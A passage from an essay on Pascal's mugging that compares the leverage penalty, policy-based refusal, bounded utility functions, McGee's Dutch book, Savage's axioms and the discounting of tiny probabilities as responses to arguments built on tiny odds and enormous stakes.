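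The mugger can reply that if a torn sky would change Yudkowsky's mind, and no evidence can have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), then he must already give the story a probability of at least 1/10^(10^26). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, that probability is more than enough reason to pay now. Yudkowsky still refuses. He concedes that this is logically incoherent, but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. Somebody who cannot tell whether a theorem follows from their axioms might give it a probability of 50%. Shown a lemma that is clearly plausible and clearly implies the theorem, they might give 90% to the lemma and theorem together, and then raise the theorem alone to 91%. They have learned what their earlier beliefs implied, without learning anything new about the world. Yudkowsky insists, however, that the mugger must produce the evidence rather than ask him to imagine it. He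 could not raise the probability of every claim he might be wrong about, because the total would exceed 1.

The comparison does not support that restriction. In the mathematical case, *thinking* about the lemma is enough to change the estimate, so thinking about a torn sky should be enough too. Suppose Yudkowsky now gives a 10^−12 chance to seeing a torn sky, and that after seeing one he would give the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of being honest. His present probability that the mugger is honest must then be at least 10^−15. Probabilities must add up to 1, but that does not force his estimate lower. Nobody can consider anything like 10^(10^26) hypotheses in a lifetime, so a person could give each one a probability of 1/10^(10^26) without the total exceeding 1. Limited computing power might excuse a lower estimate from someone who had never thought about the torn sky, but Yudkowsky had thought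 about it, since he wrote the scene.

### Combining the two penalties

Despite these doubts, Yudkowsky could not find a better prior than one that uses both penalties. The leverage penalty alone allows odd bargaining. If the probability that the mugger will save 3↑↑↑3 people is exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, paying him five dollars saves one life in expectation. The listener could instead ask him to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny. If he agrees, the probability that he will do so is 500/3↑↑↑3, so the listener can now expect to save one life for a penny.

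The same flaw keeps the sum of expected gains from converging. Under the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one life to the sum, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives adds another, and so on forever. With the complexity penalty as well, a hypothesis that takes K bits to specify and puts N lives at stake has a prior of about 2^−K/N, so it adds at most 2^−K lives and the sum converges. The combined rule also makes the listener harder to persuade. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits, evidence of a billion to one raises the expected gain to only about 10^−21 lives, and he would need evidence of about 10^30 to one to raise it to one life.

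De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out, because his proof requires a computable lower bound on the probabilities, and dividing each probability by the number of lives at stake removes that bound.

Yudkowsky also asked what the world would have to be like for these probabilities to be accurate. He started from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematically possible universe exists. A universe whose program has K bits would receive 2^−K of reality, divided among everything in it. A person in a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people would have 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's reality. Yudkowsky called this quantity "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, himself included, would mistake the idea for an explanation. He saw some support for it in quantum mechanics, where the total amplitude stays constant as it divides between branches. The idea resembles Wei Dai's weighting of people, except that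 the weights describe how real each person is rather than how much each person matters.

He called his proposal "both recent and weak" and worried that it might have absurd consequences for reasoning about which observer one is. He first described the problem as "semi-open", then later changed this to "wide-open".

### Refusing as a policy

Someone who judges the policy of paying instead of the single payment can also refuse the mugger in the alley and pay him after the sky opens, without giving his story a probability of one in a googolplex. Robbers carry weapons because people hand money to armed robbers, and a person who pays anyone with a big enough story will likewise meet more people with stories. This reason for refusing disappears once the mugger has torn open the sky, because a being who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than lying.

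This explains the behaviour of ordinary people well, but it does not give an agent with linear utility enough reason to refuse the mugger. The agent would lose money and time by attracting swindlers, but without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance that the mugger is honest about 3↑↑↑3 lives outweighs those losses. A defender can answer that the policy also affects everyone else who reasons the same way, including people in other universes, and that there may be vast numbers of them too.

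Alex Mennen's *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* describes a universe with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord, a being who runs the universe as a simulation, approaches one copy and will kill all the others unless that copy pays. Mennen favours updateless decision theory, on which an agent should follow whichever policy would have looked best before it had any evidence. On this theory, you don't have to ask how likely you are to be the copy he approaches, so the factor of 1/3↑↑↑3 doesn't apply, and you should adopt a policy of paying.

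Other people pointed out that a universe with the same number of copies of you and no Matrix Lords is far more probable. If swindlers approach one in 10^10 of those copies, a policy of paying loses five dollars 3↑↑↑3/10^10 times, so you should refuse. Mennen answered with a universe of (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies, in which Matrix Lords approach 3↑↑↑3 of them and each controls the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. Considering that universe makes paying the better policy again, but considering an equally large universe with only swindlers reverses the answer. Mennen compares this with the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no value because the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

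The combined penalty gives a finite sum when an agent evaluates one act from its own position. But every copy of the agent follows the same policy, so evaluating a policy multiplies the stakes by the number of copies and cancels the penalty. Mennen illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to contain one person or two. If everyone can bet on the number, a policy of betting on two pays off twice when it wins, so it is worthwhile at odds of up to 2:1. The Self-Indication Assumption, the rule that brought the original problem back in the 2007 thread, gives the same odds.

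Mennen accepts that a fixed total amount of reality would solve the convergence problem. Suppose an agent thinks its own share is 10^−100 of the total. A mugger who claims power over 3↑↑↑3 times that share is also claiming that the agent's share is far smaller than it thought. If the agent gives this less than a 10^−100 chance, it can refuse, because on its own estimate of its share, the mugger could control at most 10^100 times as much reality as the agent has. But Mennen sees no strong reason to think that such a total exists, since there might be no natural way to divide it across an infinite, uniform universe.

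### Is existential risk a mugging?

People also apply the name "Pascal's mugging" to charities that try to prevent human extinction, because these charities cite enormous stakes when they ask for money. Yudkowsky disliked this enough to regret inventing the term. He argued that high stakes do not by themselves make a probability low, and that our own universe is too small to cause the problem he had in mind.

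He supports the second point with a calculation. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for at most a century each, and he takes the future of the reachable universe to be worth very roughly 10^80 centuries of life. If as many as n people can share responsibility for an outcome, and m decisions of similar size can settle each person's fate, a randomly chosen member of a population of X has at most an nm/X chance of being in such a position. With n = 10^11, m = 10 and X = 10^80, the prior probability of being one of the early humans on whom everything depends is

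(10^11 × 10) / 10^80 = 10^−68.

Overcoming that penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room provides them. At face value, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to creatures who would see anything like it, so the experience favours being an early human by about 10^69 to one. Being among the 10^4 people who contribute most to saving the future is less probable by a further factor of only 10^7. Yudkowsky says that someone who dismisses such a role as too grand to believe should find it even harder to believe that they live on Earth.

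He also criticises people who reason that most people who think they are this important are deluded. They start with a modest improbability, perhaps one in a million, and then discount all contrary evidence as possible further delusion. They end up like the Muggle without using a number like a googolplex. The entry *Pascal's Mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can, likewise says that the mugging does not appear to affect the case for high-stakes causes.

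Yudkowsky's calculation shows that we can know we live at an influential time. It does not show that any particular donation has a reasonable chance of making a difference. He expects early humans to find plenty of medium-sized chances to do so, which would make tiny ones unnecessary, but not every appeal meets that standard. In a dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, has a stranger in a pub ask a descendant of Pascal for a pint. A secret organisation, the stranger says, is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery also makes vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million. Ten quadrillion people might live on Earth in the next billion years, so the pint is worth

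10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but he could still expect to save a tenth of a life for the price of a beer. The stranger then warns him that every choice he makes will involve the same calculation. For example, driving to one shop rather than another slightly changes the chance of hitting a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

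The leverage penalty does not help Pascal in Balfour's case. He can tell from the pub that he is an early human, so the only improbable part left is that he is the decisive one among about 10^11. His probability of 10^−15 is already lower than 1 in 10^11. The stranger also cannot keep raising the offer, because the size of the future comes from published estimates. Balfour's case lacks the ever-larger offers of the original, but it still raises the question of whether a one-in-a-quadrillion chance should ever determine what someone does.

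Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks the answer depends on the kind of improbability. He compares a man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, he would ignore the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits the way we think the world works. Magic is possible only if our best understanding of the world is badly wrong, and Kaczmarek holds that a rational agent may ignore such possibilities. By this test, a project to prevent a pandemic is a long shot rather than a mugging. The test is less useful against Balfour's stranger, whose story is ridiculous but breaks no law of nature.

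Such small chances are hard to estimate. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, extends Bostrom's story by making Pascal aware that he makes mistakes. Half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but he cannot tell which are which, so the true average is about 5 × 10^−17. When he guesses the higher figure, an offer that seems to be worth 1.5 times the price is really worth about 0.75 times the price. Russell suggests that errors in tiny probabilities generally tend to inflate expected values, because overestimating by a factor of ten adds more than underestimating by a factor of ten takes away. Donors choosing between bed nets and a speculative project should therefore lower their estimate of the project's value. Strangely, the same reasoning implies that if Pascal guesses the *lower* figure, he has probably guessed too low and should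 be keener to pay a mugger who looks especially dishonest.

### Extreme disbelief as the least bad option

Some people accept the Muggle's position because every alternative seems worse. An agent that lets large enough stakes outweigh any odds will give up a wonderful future for a tiny chance of a better one. One that refuses must either turn down some gambles that look obviously good or have circular preferences. Defenders of extreme disbelief would rather keep expected utility and assume, before looking at any evidence, that vast influence is improbable in proportion to its size. The assumption still allows ordinary long shots, so a voter with a one-in-N chance of deciding an election that affects N people can have a good reason to vote.

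The natural objection to the leverage penalty is that it is wishful thinking, because it derives a belief about the world from a dislike of what would otherwise follow. Its defenders reply that we do something similar when we prefer simple hypotheses. After a coin has landed heads 99 times, we can conclude that it will probably land heads again only if we already assume that the world tends to follow simple rules. Nobody can learn anything without some assumption of this kind, even though we cannot justify it from experience without arguing in a circle.

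The two assumptions respond differently to evidence. A preference for simplicity gives way when the data favour a complicated theory, but a prior of one in a googolplex never does, as the dark-energy equations showed. Extreme disbelief is also no help when the odds are known. If a fair lottery offered a one-in-10^100 chance of an astronomically good outcome, the agent would have nothing to disbelieve and would still have to decide what the ticket was worth. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much anyone should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomical gain. "Fanaticism" is the view that any finite sacrifice can be worth making if the possible gain is large enough, and "anti-fanaticism" is the denial of that view. Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes between the two and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of each. On that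 view, a person may refuse a long shot without believing that it is impossible.

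## Should the utility function be bounded instead?

The leverage penalty lowers the probability of the mugger's claim and leaves the value of his offer alone. A bounded utility function does the reverse. The mugger can still name any number he likes, but past some point a larger number adds almost nothing to what he is offering. Bostrom's Pascal gives him a 1-in-10^16 chance of being honest and values the wallet at 1 util, or one happy day. If no outcome can be worth more than 10^12 utils to Pascal, the best possible offer has an expected value of

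10^−16 × 10^12 = 0.0001 util,

and he keeps the wallet. With a ceiling of 10^20 utils, the same sum comes to 10,000 utils and he hands it over. So a bound is not enough by itself. It must also be lower than the cost divided by the probability, which here is 10^16 utils.

Whether Pascal can accept a ceiling that low depends on what he cares about. If he wants 80 years of happy life for each of 8 billion people to count in full, he needs a ceiling of about 2.3 × 10^14 utils, and the mugger's best offer is worth only 0.02 util. If he wants the same for the ten quadrillion future people in Balfour's story, he needs a ceiling of about 3 × 10^20 utils, and he hands over his wallet. To resist a mugger who makes threats, he also needs a floor, and the same arithmetic applies to it.

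Replacing an unbounded utility function with a bounded one changes some choices between gambles, even if both functions rank outcomes in the same order. One participant in the 2007 thread thought that a bound would change nothing, because replacing a positive utility function f with f/(f + 1) gives a function that never reaches 1 and preserves the ranking of outcomes. But suppose f is 1 for a modest prize, 4 for a large one and 0 for nothing. An agent using f prefers a 50% chance of the large prize (0.5 × 4 = 2) to the modest one for certain (1). After the change, the modest prize is worth 1/2 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4, so the agent takes the modest prize. Only multiplying utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Adopting a bound therefore means adopting different values, and its supporters have to show that they are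 better, or at least that the unbounded ones don't work.

### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) set out his bets in a convenient form in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent wins or loses utils depending on when that happens.

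| | Tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | Never tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 0 | +0.0625 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 4 pays 45 utils if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the bets continue forever. Each new bet risks one util more than the previous bet could win, and its prize is slightly more than twice what it risks. Winning is half as likely as losing, so each bet is worth taking on its own. But an agent that takes them all loses 1 util however the coin lands.

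An agent that stops after N bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^N utils. This gain comes from the chance that the first tails falls on toss N, so that the agent wins the last bet and has no later bet on which to lose the winnings. With infinitely many bets there is no last one, so this chance disappears. A ceiling on utility prevents the trick because the prizes have to roughly double each time, and eventually the bookmaker has nothing valuable enough to offer.

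Arntzenius and colleagues would rather keep unbounded utility and reject the inference from "each bet is worth taking" to "take all the bets". They compare the agent to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece, yet she would be foolish to take them all. In a finite problem, they argue, an option that is better whatever else one chooses belongs in the best overall plan. Eve has no best plan, since she can always improve a finite plan by adding a piece. If she decides all at once, she can take a large finite number. If she must decide piece by piece, and can neither commit herself in advance nor influence her later choices, they accept that she will rationally take every piece and be expelled, which they blame on her inability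 to bind herself.

Eve's trap does not require unbounded utility, since the value of one finite apple to her is limited. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* (2008) makes a similar point with an agent whose utility cannot exceed 1. The agent is offered half a util today, then the chance to swap it for 0.75 tomorrow, then for 0.875 the day after, and so on. If it accepts every swap, it never collects anything. Bounding utility therefore stops McGee's bets, but an agent can still lose out over an infinite sequence of choices.

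Yudkowsky said that his usual reply would be to doubt that anyone could offer such a game, since he never encounters an infinity. This reply bounds the casino's resources and leaves the player's values alone. He chose not to rely on it because he could imagine a universe in which McGee's resources did keep growing. His concession was reasonable, because a limit on what casinos own is a fact about the world that an agent could be wrong about, and Pascal's mugger exploits the tiny probability that such a limit does not hold.

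### What the axioms require

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, the utility function is always bounded.

The St. Petersburg game shows why an unbounded utility function conflicts with Savage's axioms. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the player gets 2^n utils if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of game adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose a second game is identical except that it pays 3 utils instead of 2 when the first toss is tails. The agent should prefer this second game because it is better. But the agent should also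 prefer the original game to any single prize in the second, since each prize is finite. By Savage's seventh axiom, an agent that prefers a gamble to every possible result of another must like the first gamble at least as much as the second. The agent should therefore like the original game at least as much as the better one, which is a contradiction. Such a game is impossible if the utility function is bounded.

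Defenders of unbounded utility can appeal to an older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which takes probabilities as given and allows utility to be unbounded. But it only covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't justify using expected utility in the infinite sums that cause trouble for a Solomonoff reasoner. They can also revise Savage's axioms. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on LessWrong, proposes axioms that allow acts of infinite expected utility, such as the St. Petersburg game, as "second-class citizens" and exclude worse cases from the start, such as a version of that game in which every other prize is a penalty. So Savage's theorem is a strong argument for a bound only if his seventh axiom has to hold for every infinite gamble.

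Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a utility function. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that the agent would always swap a prize for a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. A lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. The agent replaces "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the first prize, the first prize with a coin toss between nothing and the second, and so on. It prefers every replacement, so it should prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery gives nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the old lottery, so the agent must prefer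 the lottery to itself.

The result is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Take a lottery with payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected utility are

1/2 − 3/4 + 9/8 − 27/16 + …

If the agent groups the terms in pairs starting with the first, every pair is negative, so the lottery is made up entirely of bad gambles. If it sets the first term aside and pairs the rest, every part is positive, so the lottery is made up entirely of good gambles. Christiano thinks anyone who still keeps unbounded utilities should probably stop basing decisions on probabilities.

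Several commenters objected that an agent's possible beliefs need not include these lotteries. Unbounded utility causes no contradiction if extreme outcomes are always improbable enough for the sums to converge, as the leverage penalty is meant to ensure. Christiano answered that his own beliefs about how many happy people the universe might contain already seem to have no finite average. If so, excluding the St. Petersburg game as contrived doesn't help, because an ordinary person's uncertainty about the size of the universe raises the same problem.

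### What a ceiling costs

A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* pointed out that a bound on utility guarantees the expected value of many bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values, so an agent can safely take them one at a time. Yudkowsky called the bound a "hack" that would give the agent "the wrong morality". He said the agent would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a decillion (10^33) units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units, which seemed to him "simply stupid".

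LessWrong commenters have discussed a more extreme example, in which the utility of n good lives is U(n) = 1 − 1/n². Ten good lives have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with a 10% chance of no lives, has an expected utility of just under 0.9, so the agent prefers the ten lives. The agent is also almost indifferent to enormous losses. A fall from 10^100 lives to 10 billion lowers its utility by only 10^−20, and it would accept that loss to avoid a one-in-10^19 risk of having no lives.

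The example depends on where the function flattens out. With U(n) = n/(n + 10^12), ten lives have a utility of about 10^−11, so the 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 lives is far better. But making the function flatten out later does not remove the problem. If utility approaches an upper limit as lives are added, there is always some number of good lives that the agent would rather have for certain than a 90% chance of any larger number. Supporters of a bound have to say that this preference is acceptable when the number is large enough.

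Mennen argues that a bounded utility function fits what most people already believe. He asks us to choose between a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Linear utility favours the gamble by a factor of ten, but he expects almost everyone to refuse it. The example doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, so doubts about the mugger's honesty are irrelevant. He also imagines someone who can either live n more normal years or relive the coming year n times, losing their memory of it each time. If a life were worth the sum of its years, repeating an above-average year would be better, but people care about how their experiences fit together.

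These examples are good evidence against linear utility, but they do not show that utility is bounded. Utility could grow with the logarithm of the number of lives. That would explain the first choice but still leave the agent open to the mugger, because the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 is itself a tower of nearly as many threes. Mennen argues for a bound from the mugging itself. Unbounded utility means that for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to be worth five dollars at those odds. Someone who would refuse to pay at fixed odds, however large the prize, therefore has bounded utility by definition. A defender of the leverage penalty can reply that the odds are not fixed, but then faces the problem of the torn sky again.

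He takes a subtler argument for linear utility more seriously. If the universe is vast and each of us affects only a small part of it, any smooth utility function will be nearly straight over the range we can affect, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. This is a good reason to value saving 20,000 birds ten times as much as saving 2,000. It gives little reason to apply linear utility to 3↑↑↑3 lives, since the mugger's offer is attractive because the change would be so large.

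*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, argues for a bound partly from introspection. When its author imagines an ideal world, further improvements seem to matter less and less. Someone who valued only paper clips would not experience this, since they could always add more. One commenter worried that this sense of completeness might come from people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Another asked how anyone could find the bound, arguing that one low enough to matter in practice looks like ordinary insensitivity to scale, while one as high as 3↑↑↑↑3 might as well not exist. The author put the bound somewhat above the best future he hopes for. The second commenter also predicted a "utility death" for anyone who got close to their maximum and cared less and less about each new thing.

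Pascal can resist the mugger only if the bound on his utility is low compared with the value of what is in his wallet, and the author's answer about the height of the bound leaves this out. A utility function can keep rising until the universe is full of happy people and still have a low bound in utils, if most of the rise comes early.

### Where is the agent now?

If utility depends on how much good the whole universe contains, a person also needs to know how close the universe already is to the upper bound. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because the value of a gamble today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. This dependence also gives the mugger a way to exploit agents with bounded utility functions. People on LessWrong were already discussing that possibility in 2012.

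With U(n) = 1 − 1/n², one more life adds about 2/n³ and the remaining distance to the ceiling is 1/n², so that distance is worth n/2 additional lives. If the universe contains only the 8 billion people on Earth, the mugger can offer at most the equivalent of 4 billion lives, and at odds of 1 in 10^16 his offer is worth less than a millionth of a life. If another 10^20 people live in distant galaxies, he can offer the equivalent of 5 × 10^19 lives, and at the same odds his offer is worth 5,000 lives. The agent is much closer to its ceiling in the second case, but its other options have lost even more of their value than the mugger's offer has.

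An exponential function, U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K), avoids this, because the distance to the ceiling is always worth K additional lives. But if the total can be negative, as it would be in a universe with more suffering than happiness, this function has no floor, and the mugger can use threats again. Linear and exponential functions are the only smooth ones for which the amount of good elsewhere never affects a choice. None of them has both a ceiling and a floor, so a function with both must sometimes make decisions depend on distant places or the distant past.

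A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* asked whether people who are not certain that their utility function is bounded, since nobody can look up their own, should act as if it were unbounded because more would then be at stake. That would bring back the original problem. But the argument assumes a common scale for comparing the bounded and unbounded functions, and utility functions do not come with one.

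A commenter in the 2025 thread cited a conflict, described by Kosonen in 2022, between bounded utility and ex ante Pareto, the principle that an agent should choose an option if everyone affected has better prospects under it. Suppose 100 people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or can all share one gamble with a 90% chance of 2 units each and a 10% chance of none. The gamble gives each person higher expected welfare, at 1.8 units. But if overall utility is W/(W + 1), where W is total welfare, the certain option has a utility of 100/101, or about 0.99, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 200/201, or about 0.90. The agent therefore chooses the certain option, even though everyone has better prospects under the gamble. It could avoid this by bounding each person's utility and adding up the results, but the sum would be unbounded if there were no limit on the number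 of people.

### Ignoring small probabilities, and a three-way choice

Someone who wants every life to count equally can ignore very small probabilities instead of bounding the utility function. Kaj Sotala suggests this in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), though he admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Philosophers call this rule Nicolausian discounting, and Bradley Monton defended a version of it in 2019. It lets an agent value a billion lives exactly a thousand times as much as a million and still ignore the mugger. The rule also has some justification, because expected value is a good guide to gambles that people take many times, and nobody takes one-in-10^16 gambles often enough to expect a win.

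Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble because they can be parts of larger ones. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below 1 in 10^15 and would pay a penny to remove a 1-in-10^14 risk of death. If it will face that risk only when a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is the single red one, the overall risk is 1 in 10^16. The agent won't pay before the draw, even though it would pay after seeing a red ball. Christiano finds such reversals bizarre and considers a bound much more appealing. An agent with a bounded utility function still calculates expected utility in the ordinary way, so it never has to decide which probabilities to ignore.

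Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that some discomfort is unavoidable. In their example, a person starts with 100 more years of life for certain. Each trade reduces the probability by a tenth of a percent and makes the life vastly longer, which looks like a good trade. After about 37,000 trades, the probability is 1 in 10^16. Someone who accepts every trade, and whose preferences are transitive (if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A), must prefer almost certain immediate death to another century of life. A commenter on Christiano's post noticed that Yudkowsky had published essentially the same argument in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which credits a comment by Wei Dai.

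A theory must therefore be reckless, be timid or reject transitivity. A reckless theory implies that for any good outcome and any positive probability, there is some finite prize for which that probability of winning is better than getting the good outcome for certain. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Maximising an unbounded utility function is reckless even with a leverage penalty, which only makes the worst gambles less likely to arise.

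A bound on utility and a probability cut-off both make an agent timid, but under different conditions. A cut-off makes the agent timid at the threshold even when the stakes are ordinary, because no prize can compensate for a probability that falls just below it. A bounded agent becomes timid only when the prize's utility is already close to the bound. Raising the bound means the agent becomes timid only at larger prizes, but it also lets the mugger offer more.
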